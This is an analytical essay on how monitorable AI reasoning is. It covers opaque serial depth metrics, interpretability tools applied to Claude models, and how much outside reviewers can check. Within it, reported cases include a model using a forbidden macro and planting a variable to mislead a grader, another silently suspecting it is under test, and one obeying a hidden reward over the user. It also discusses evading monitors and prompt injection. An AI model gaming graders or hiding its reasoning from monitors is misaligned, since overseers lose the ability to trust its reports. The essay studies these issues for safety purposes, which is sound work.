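A developer that wants to report its depth needs fixed rules about what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues wrote theirs so that the developer can apply them before training, when it can still choose another design. They treat an output as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
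- It contains only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, with no new symbols or internal states added.
- Nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.

They also rule out training that adjusts the model by tracing errors back through the tokens, because this could turn words into arbitrary signals.

Redwood's circuits are more permissive than DeepMind's. A gate may apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to $10^{26}$ gates. One gate can therefore do the work of several in DeepMind's version. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 73 steps for each of the 22 blocks with sliding-window attention, 79 for each of the four with full attention and 32 for the output:

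$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

For the same model, DeepMind's researchers calculated an opaque serial depth of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their program. A depth figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer explains how it calculated the figure.

For an ordinary transformer with $L$ blocks, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, Redwood's depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

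By this measure, none of the open models that reason in text exceeds 17,000. Their depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of active parameter count. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold per year. Running a model's blocks twice would double depth immediately.

Some models feed back something between a word and an internal state: a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by how likely each token is. Redwood and DeepMind disagree about whether such mixtures are interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think they are, because they still consist of tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues think they aren't, because the model never saw mixtures like these in pretraining.

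Whether these mixtures count as readable changes DiffusionGemma's result by a factor of 26. The model revises a 256-token passage over up to 48 rounds and passes a mixture for each position from one round to the next. If the mixtures are unreadable, its opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which reduces the higher figure by about two thirds.

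Engels and colleagues tested whether the mixtures carry hidden information. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, the model did as well as before on math, science and programming tests. In a related test that kept only fairly likely tokens, most of those tokens were guesses at the final text or close to it. The model was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. The researchers concede that their argument is not conclusive and that a model trained differently might use its mixtures in less readable ways.

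For DiffusionGemma, I would trust this evidence over a general rule. Redwood's stricter rule is better for regular reporting, because it doesn't require new experiments on each model and doesn't let a developer make its figure 26 times smaller by choosing a favorable interpretation.

### What Redwood asks developers to report

In its September 10, 2026 proposal, Redwood Research asks developers to report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. These include internal prototypes that customers never use. Redwood wants scientists to learn about a new design before it reaches a product, when a developer can more easily abandon it.

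The report should ideally give the greatest depth among models in significant use and the depth of typical ones. Sheffield and colleagues add that the greatest depth at which a model still works well could also be informative. For a looped model that normally runs two passes but works well with 32, the report would then have to cover both settings.

Redwood suggests giving each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way. This removes much of the disagreement over counting. The program's absolute figures are 28% higher than those calculated by hand, but the ratios nearly match: Gemma 3 27B is 2.60 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B by hand and 2.59 times by the program.

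The developer would have to choose the reference model carefully. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a very high depth because it normalizes a small table of 16 numbers over and over, twice in each of its 61 layers. These calculations add 12,200 steps but use no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues consider the result a flaw in their measure. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the reference would make the developer's own model look shallower than it is, so an ordinary transformer would be a fairer choice.

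Third parties would verify the figures without needing to see the design. Redwood thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the evaluator. An interviewer could ask how many block applications a token can go through, which internal states survive from one token to the next, and whether early loops ever read entries from late ones. Engineers could answer without showing any code, and several of them would have to agree to tell the same lie.

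Interviews protect less well against honest mistakes. An engineer might multiply the number of blocks by the number of loops and forget that the loops share a cache. The developer could reduce this risk by running DeepMind's program on its own code while the evaluator watches. If the model uses operations the program doesn't support, the developer would have to extend the program first.

Redwood also wants developers to publish their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed. This would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method makes a near-frontier model much deeper. The proposed stress tests give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and measure whether it can complete the side task without a monitor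 noticing. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to hide the side task.

Finally, each developer would publish a policy on architectures that allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these architectures, what evidence would show that one is still easy to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also asks developers to say roughly how much research goes into these designs, using measures such as the share of computing power and the number of researchers.

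### What a depth figure misses

Opaque serial depth measures how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but hardly reflects how much happens at each step. In Redwood's formula, increasing a model's width from 4,096 to 16,384 raises the depth per block by only 9% for a text of a million tokens. The wider blocks have 16 times as many parameters and could do far more work in parallel. The measure excludes parallel work by design, but a wider model may need fewer steps to solve the same problem.

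Opaque serial depth also doesn't capture most effects of training. If reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unreadable, Redwood's figure stays the same, because the tokens still come from a model that first learned human language. The figure also stays the same if a developer trains a model to do several written steps in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a measure that developers can calculate before training.

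They are more worried about a shallow model that learns from the outputs of a deep one. It could acquire skills it would not have developed by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. They recommend that developers disclose any such training.

Opaque serial depth also captures communication between agents poorly, because agents that share parts of their KV caches could exchange a great deal of unreadable information with only a small increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total amount of computation in a group of models that exchange information without using readable text. Connecting 1,000 agents through their internal states could raise this measure about a thousandfold.

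The measure works best for detecting a large change in design. It leaves out too much for a ratio of 1.3 between two ordinary transformers to be much help in judging which is easier to monitor. A ratio of 1,000 would mean that the model with the greater depth can reason at length without writing anything down, and its developer would need other evidence that monitors can still follow its reasoning.

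### How much one figure would reveal

Suppose a developer's report implies a depth of 10,000 in Redwood's units for a text of a million tokens. A competitor that assumed an ordinary transformer could use the formula to estimate the number of blocks, getting about 118 for a width of 4,096 and about 108 for a width of 16,384. The competitor would learn roughly how many times blocks are applied, but almost nothing about the width or the rest of the design. If the developer rounded the multiple, the competitor would learn even less.

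An unusually high figure would be more useful to competitors, but it is also what the public most needs to know. Redwood acknowledges that its proposal would make companies share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies this disclosure.

Reports on prototypes would harm developers more than reports on finished models. If three of five prototypes were ten times as deep as the rest, competitors would learn where the company's research was heading, perhaps months before a product appeared. An evaluator could reduce this harm by receiving the full distribution of depths in confidence and publishing only the maximum, but outside scientists would then learn less about how depth affects monitorability.

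No developer appears to have publicly adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Google DeepMind has published depth figures for its open models Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma. The closest equivalent for a closed model is Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4, but it predates the proposal and uses another closed model as its reference. Pachocki did not define the unit, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) explained it as the number of layers a model runs in sequence.

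The comparison with GPT-4 gives only a rough idea of how Astra's depth compares with that of its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. OpenAI could settle this by using gpt-oss-120b as the reference instead, since anyone can download that model and calculate its depth.

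## Claude: interpretability research inside and outside the developer

Anthropic does not appear to have published a layer count or a depth figure for any Claude model. The opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a "large language model", a term that would also fit a looped transformer or a text diffusion model. But Anthropic also employs interpretability researchers, who try to work out what Claude is computing from its internal numbers. To explain their methods, they have to name the parts of the model they work on, so their papers describe some of Claude's architecture in passing.

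### Architecture mentioned in passing

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They describe the stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and say that it is smaller than the feedforward layer. They say they left out the model's size, the units on some charts and the real tokenizer for safety and competitive reasons. Their formulas give the stream's width only as the letter $D$.

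Readers had to guess the width of Sonnet's residual stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a dictionary of 34 million concepts, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* calculates the ratio of that number to the stream's width. The ratio is 2,833 if Sonnet has GPT-3's width of about 12,000, and about 4,100 if Sonnet is closer to the open Llama model with 70 billion parameters, whose width is about 8,200. Somebody who wanted to repeat the experiment at the same ratio on an open model would need to know Sonnet's actual width.

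Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write more directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the models they study are "transformer-based language models" that output tokens one at a time and consist of attention and feedforward layers. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that a research model used for testing has 18 layers but does not give Haiku's layer count.

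The newest of the papers, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, covers Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Its tool reads the residual stream at a layer described only as two-thirds of the way through each model. Anthropic released the same tool for an open model as *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, a name that appears to give the exact layer, number 20 of 28.

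The developer's own staff have stated plainly that Claude 3.5 Haiku was a transformer. The method used in the two 2025 papers also suggests that Haiku very probably sent each token once through a stack of distinct blocks. The method gives every layer its own set of learned parts, so a block that ran several times would have needed special treatment, which the papers would have had to describe. Haiku could still have been a mixture of experts, because the method uses only the combined output of each feedforward layer, which a mixture of experts also has.

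The evidence is a little weaker for the other models. Templeton and colleagues present their work as a test of whether the method scales to state-of-the-art transformers, which implies that Sonnet was one. The 2026 paper mentions layers, a residual stream and attention in Opus 4.6, but a model with hybrid attention also has all of these. The phrase "two-thirds of the way through" doesn't exclude looping either, because a model that runs 22 blocks twice reaches that point at about the seventh block of its second pass.

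None of these papers covers the Claude Fable models, which Anthropic released later. The Fable models probably have a residual stream and some attention, since nearly all strong open models do, but this is a guess based on other companies' models. According to TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026), Kye Gomez started a project to reconstruct a related model, Claude Mythos, from first principles because Anthropic had released no technical paper. The result is a looped transformer with the same layout as Huginn. Gomez had no access to Mythos' weights, so the code shows that such a network can be written but isn't evidence about Mythos' architecture.

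### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning, because networks seem to store many more concepts than they have numbers. The leading explanation is that each concept has a direction, a particular mixture of many numbers, and that the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions, which researchers call features. Templeton and colleagues proceeded as follows:

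1. They ran text through Claude and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer, one list of numbers $x$ per token.
2. An encoder multiplied $x$ by a learned matrix, added offsets and replaced negative results with zero. This gave an activity $f_i$ for each of up to 34 million features.
3. A decoder multiplied each activity by the feature's direction $d_i$ and added everything up, together with a fixed offset $b$.
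4. Training adjusted both parts to rebuild $x$ accurately with as little total activity as possible.

In symbols, the rebuilt list and the quantity that training reduces are

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Suppose the stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "bridge", (0, 1) for "San Francisco" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Golden Gate Bridge". The state (1.2, 1.6) can be written as twice the third direction, or as 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second. Both versions rebuild the state perfectly, but the activities add up to 2 for the first version and 2.8 for the second. With $\lambda = 5$, the value used for Sonnet, the losses are 10 and 14, so training favors the single specific feature.

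The real dictionary contains a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which also responds to pictures of the bridge even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the stream. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

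Researchers test whether a feature does what its label suggests by setting its activity by hand and letting the model continue. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for insecure code to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a C program that copied a string into a space one byte too small. They also asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Claude answered Sacramento after going through intermediate steps that it didn't write down. The features that contributed most to the answer were those for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals.

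The method depends on the architecture because its first step assumes that one list of numbers carries everything the higher layers receive from the layers below at that position. In an ordinary transformer, that list is the residual stream, a running sum of the layers' outputs. Templeton and colleagues chose to read the stream partly because a concept may be spread over several layers, and the stream adds their outputs together. In Kimi K3, a layer can also draw on separate summaries of earlier blocks, so an autoencoder that read K3 at a single point would miss any information that bypassed that point.

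### Tracing a calculation from layer to layer

An autoencoder at one layer shows what the network represents there, but not how it got there. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the feedforward layers. At each layer $\ell$ it reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes feature activities $a^{\ell}$. It then uses the features of that layer and all earlier ones to predict the feedforward output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$:

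$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The researchers then fix the attention weights and normalization factors at the values Claude computed for a given prompt. The features now affect each other only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to any other and to the answer.

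Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This experiment matters more than the graph because it tests Claude directly, while the graph describes a model that imitates Claude.

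The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because it holds attention fixed, its main gap is that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, but not how attention found the right name.

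The graphs are also a poor guide to how many steps a model takes in sequence. In the 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one that treated each layer separately. On one prompt, the cross-layer version turned a path of seven Copenhagen features into features at the first layer. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the same tendency in a toy network whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a deep chain of logical steps with a sum of shallow ones that gave the same results, and the usual penalties on feature activity encouraged this. An estimate of Claude's serial depth from such a graph would therefore probably be too low.

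### Turning internal states into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders leave researchers with thousands of features to interpret, while natural language autoencoders produce text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an internal state in place of a token's embedding and writes a short explanation of it. The second copy, cut off after the layer the state came from, tries to rebuild the state from the explanation. Reinforcement learning rewards explanations that allow a close match, and the rebuilt states eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

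Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku picks a line's rhyme before it starts writing the line. Using the new method, researchers found the same in Opus 4.6. At the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, converted the difference back into numbers and added it to the model's state. About half the time, the poem then rhymed on "mouse" or "house".

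Anthropic has used the tool in safety tests. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions had forbidden and put a variable called `No_macro_used=True` in its script. The tool's explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output did not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, explanations showed that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

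A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have missed both. Tools like this become more valuable as models do more of their reasoning without text, but they are not yet a substitute for reasoning that can be read directly. The explanations often contain invented details, such as a quotation that was never in the prompt, and errors about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single claims. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million.

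### Carrying the methods to other architectures

In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried three methods designed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent networks. One method steers a model by adding a vector to its internal state, another reads its provisional predictions from middle layers, and the third extracts correct answers from models trained to give false ones. Most of the methods worked, which is encouraging, but the models were small and the methods were simpler than transcoders.

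For newer designs, the formulas above indicate what researchers would have to change.

| Design | Sparse autoencoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | No change | Has to imitate the router's choices as well as the experts |
| Hybrid attention | No change | Has to hold the linear layers' fading and writing rates fixed, as well as the attention weights |
| Looped transformer | Gets a different state on each pass | Has to treat each pass as further layers |
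| Several parallel residual streams | Has to read all of them together | Has to read and write all of them |
| Latent feedback | Still works at each token | Has to follow a path from the top layer down to the next token |

Looping makes transcoders much larger. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder matrix for each layer's own output and for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, which comes to 253 matrices for 22 layers. If the 22 blocks run twice and researchers treat them as 44 layers, it needs 990. Researchers could reduce that number by reusing matrices between passes, but only if a feature means the same thing on both.

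Natural language autoencoders depend least on the model's architecture, since they need only a list of numbers read from the model and copies of the model. On a looped model, researchers would still have to choose which pass through the loop to read from.

### Reading a looped model between passes

Looping also gives researchers something an ordinary network lacks. Because Huginn trained with a varying number of passes, it has to be able to produce a sensible token after few passes as well as many. Anyone with the weights can take the state $s_r$ after pass $r$, send it through the last two blocks, written here as $C$, and read off the probabilities of the next token:

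$$p_r = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,C(s_r)\big)$$

Researchers who decoded Huginn's intermediate states in this way found them meaningful. Some concluded that looped models could be easier to interpret than ordinary ones of the same depth, because training keeps pulling their states back to a form the model can convert into words. Training doesn't do this to the middle layers of an ordinary network. The argument works best for models trained with a variable number of passes. If a model always ran exactly four, nothing in training would require its second state to be readable.

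These readouts are still much less informative than a chain of thought. If a model uses 32 passes to choose the next word of a plan, a monitor gets 32 guesses at that word but no explanation of the choice. Each new pass also works from the full state rather than the decoded word, so the model can carry forward information that never appears in the guesses.

In practice, the guesses may also hardly change between passes. In an informal test, Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same token after every pass at more than 95% of positions, and many of the remaining changes affected only the phrasing. A monitor could concentrate on the positions where the extra passes changed the token, but would still have to work out why.

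Measurements of how the states move are consistent with this. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer network in which three groups of layers loop. Within each loop, the steps between successive states became small after five to ten passes, while the steps from one group of layers to another stayed larger. The late passes seem to refine a result more than replace it. This was one small model, and the measurements cover the size and direction of the steps, not their meaning.

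A monitor could skip the decoding and use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect signs of misbehavior in the state after each pass. Fatima's *When Depth Adds Nothing*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows how easily such an experiment can mislead. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop depth scored a perfect 1.0 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

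The probes had detected the leak in the input. Control probes also scored 1.0, both on the model before reinforcement learning and on the input embeddings alone, and a single bit recording whether the leak was present reached 0.99. The loops could not improve on a perfect score, so the result doesn't show that they reveal the exploit. Fatima concludes that every study of this kind should include a control that uses only the input.

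Probing loops may still be useful, because the model was tiny and this particular exploit was detectable from the input. Fatima names three kinds of exploit for which depth should matter. A plan that a model develops only over several passes would be a natural case to test, because the input alone should not reveal it.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers outside Anthropic do not have Claude's weights, so they study open models and have to assume that what they find carries over. For the methods themselves, the assumption has held up fairly well:

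- Other groups found interpretable features in small transformers with sparse autoencoders before Anthropic scaled the method up to Sonnet.
- An open-source version of the circuit-tracing tools, released in 2025, finds a similar route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in a small Gemma model.
- Haiku adds numbers partly with rules of thumb such as "the answer ends in 5". Nikankin and colleagues had already identified heuristics of this kind in other models.
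- Chalnev independently developed a method much like natural language autoencoders at about the same time as Anthropic.

Cost is not the main obstacle. Training the natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 3,844 chip-hours for a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B. At $3 per chip-hour, the first run would cost about $1,700 and the second about $11,500.

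The details of a method carry over to other models less well than the method itself. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their tool identified the motive when applied to a layer just before the middle of the model, but not when applied to one two-thirds of the way through, the position they used for their general tests. An outsider who reused a layer position from this study in another model might examine the wrong layer and mistakenly conclude that the model had no hidden motive.

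Repeating an experiment on Gemma also tests the method rather than the claim about Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that Sonnet contains a particular feature, that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 26% of programming problems, or that Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian or Korean, Anthropic traced the problem to faulty training examples. Outsiders would need both the weights and the training data to check that explanation.

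Behavior that customers should be able to see can still be hard to reproduce. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the result depends on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and that it does not seem to appear on Anthropic's public interface.

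## Outside reviewers and the law: who may see the architecture

Some outsiders can check more about closed models than the public can. Developers invite a few organizations to test a model around its release, and European law requires developers to describe their architectures to regulators. What they can establish depends on the claim and on what the developer lets them see.

### Which claims need which access

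The table gives one published claim for each kind of access.

| Least access needed | Developer | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | OpenAI | Astra withstands 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an automated test |
| Raw chains of thought | OpenAI | Astra shows no sign of hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text |
| Description of the architecture | OpenAI | Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's |
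| Weights | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 inwardly suspected a test on 26% of a set of programming problems |
| Training records | OpenAI | Half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that supplied no training data |

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page. Customers can plant some and count how often Astra obeys, but they would need many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.21%, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

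$$1 - 0.9979^{\,n}$$

or about 10% for 50 attempts and 88% for 1,000. Jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of its refusals, are harder for customers to check. OpenAI tested Astra without the classifiers that guard the commercial product, and customers cannot switch those off.

Claims about the chain of thought often depend on judgment as well as counting. OpenAI calls it metagaming when Astra reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and oversight gaming when Astra then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI rewrote this part of the system card, removed a chart and added examples of both. Readers can judge those examples, but they would need the raw transcripts to check whether OpenAI sorted the rest correctly.

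OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker model whose output it had kept out of the training data, because a model that refuses a familiar attack may simply have learned that attack. Even with the weights, a reviewer could not confirm that this output was excluded without searching the training data or the logs of the training run. The same problem affects the alignment tests. OpenAI clarified only on September 9 which of them it had built after training, so readers of the original card could easily have misjudged how new the tests were to Astra.

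*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) divides auditors' access into three kinds. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal states, so auditors can search for attacks more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and study what it computes. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. The paper argues that audits with only black-box access miss too much, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because a clean result means little unless readers know this.

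Their argument is especially strong for architecture, since no number of queries can show whether a model loops. But auditors would need only a few pages of documentation to find out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box access provides evidence about the actual system, works regardless of what is inside it, and lets auditors easily repeat their queries. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a necessary minimum can still be insufficient. This argument also points to a weakness of documents, which may describe a design that differs from the model customers use.

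The paper goes too far when it calls the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. OpenAI lists this possibility among the limitations of Astra's alignment results, and Anthropic had to examine Claude's internal states to find suspicions of being tested that Claude had not written down.

### What reviewers had

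Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, had about three days with Astra, according to a blog post on the launch by the software company MindStudio. Apollo could see the model's reasoning on two of those days. It had never had access to the chain of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not judge for itself whether Astra's reasoning reveals less. For that comparison, the public depends on OpenAI and on the UK's AI Security Institute, which read the reasoning of both models.

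Three days is enough to run many automated tests but leaves little time to follow up on a strange result. A reviewer who finds an odd passage in a transcript may want to change the task, rerun it a few hundred times and read the new reasoning. There is no time for this if the reviewer finds the passage on the last day the reasoning is visible.

Earlier reviews also focused on behavior. For its o3 model in 2025, OpenAI gave early versions and the final candidates to outside testers, including Apollo and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes OpenAI's account of this. American and British government institutes also tested the model. Google's outside testers can turn down or switch off the safety filters, which customers cannot do. Neither company published how many organizations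 had such access.

METR's work on GPT-5 in 2025 comes closest to a review of architecture. METR could read the model's reasoning but also wanted to know whether it accurately reflected what the model was doing, so it sent OpenAI a list of statements to confirm. One was that GPT-5 had no changes in architecture or training, such as reasoning in internal states, that would make its written reasoning less faithful than that of earlier models. OpenAI confirmed the statements. METR could not inspect the design, so it published the list and said that its conclusions relied on OpenAI's answers.

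This was a sensible way to handle a fact that METR could not check. Readers can see which conclusions depend on OpenAI's answers, and a false answer to a direct question would damage OpenAI more than silence. The question is also better than a request for the architecture's name, because it covers the property that matters for monitoring. But the developer still decides what counts as making reasoning less faithful, so OpenAI could sincerely confirm the same statement for a looped model if it believed that a few loops made no difference.

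Because METR had received confidential information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, but readers cannot know whether it led METR to soften or omit anything.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts of both the redacted and unredacted versions. A reviewer with both can tell whether the redacted passages support or undermine the public conclusion, and can report that without revealing them. The same method would work for architecture. A developer could write a full account of how its design affects monitoring, redact the details and let a reviewer confirm that the remaining text is fair.

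### How companies score on architecture

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

The drop exaggerates the decline in openness. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and many of the others became stricter. The group of companies also changed, and the four newcomers all scored below the average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that cooperation fell as well, with 30% of the companies it contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%.

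But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its earlier promises.

Two indicators concern architecture. The first requires a company to disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, though the description of the architecture may be incomplete. The second requires enough detail for somebody else to build the model. Wan and colleagues give the number of companies that met most of the indicators on model information, and each company's total for that group. The individual results can be worked out from these figures.

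| Companies, with overall scores | Basic properties | Detailed architecture |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (95), AI21 Labs (66), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) | Yes | Yes |
| Writer (72) | Yes | No |
| Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | No | No |

The five companies that disclosed a detailed architecture are the same five whose main model had open weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba score poorly overall, mostly because they reveal little about data, risks and use, but anyone can read their architectures from the published model files. Among the closed developers, only Writer, which sells to businesses, passed even the basic indicator.

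Some of the companies that failed disclosed more than others. Google had described Gemini 2.5 as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Stanford CRFM gave it no point for basic properties because the model's size and components were missing, and none for detail because Google had not explained its "refinements in architectural design". OpenAI also got zero. It named no architecture for o3 and answered the question about basic properties with a sentence on reinforcement learning.

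Anthropic objected to this all-or-nothing scoring in its comments in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. It asked for either the point or a separate score for each property, since it publishes everything on the list except parameters and architecture. Anthropic is right that the indicator hides differences, but it would still get no point for architecture if the properties were scored separately.

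For safety research, the first indicator is too weak and the second too demanding. The sample answer for the first describes a decoder-only transformer with 70 billion parameters and rotary position embeddings, but it gives no layer count and does not rule out loops. The second requires a complete blueprint, which no closed developer is likely to publish. An intermediate indicator could be whether the developer discloses the model's opaque serial depth.

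The 2025 edition, published on December 9, 2025, covers o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, all of which their developers have since replaced. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Why trade secrets call for confidentiality

Anthropic told Stanford that it withholds its parameter counts and architecture to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google said it withholds its training compute because competitors could combine that number with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data to work out its approach. It also said attackers could use the same facts for reverse engineering.

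This objection to publication is plausible, because numbers that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together, as the sizes of GPT-3's layers showed. It is a much weaker objection to confidential disclosure. Both American and European law require the owner of a trade secret to take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing a design ends its trade secret protection, but showing it to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement does not. Companies already share designs with suppliers and business partners under such agreements.

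Reviewers in a confidential review may leak what they read or take a job with a competitor. A developer can reduce these risks by showing documents only on its premises, limiting the number of readers and barring them from competing work for a time. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards of this kind even for white-box access, which exposes far more than a description of the layers.

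The harder problem is deciding what a reviewer may tell the public. If the developer can veto the report, the public may learn nothing from a confidential review. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing beforehand that the reviewer will publish one specific result, whatever it is, such as the verified depth figure Redwood Research proposes.

### What European law requires

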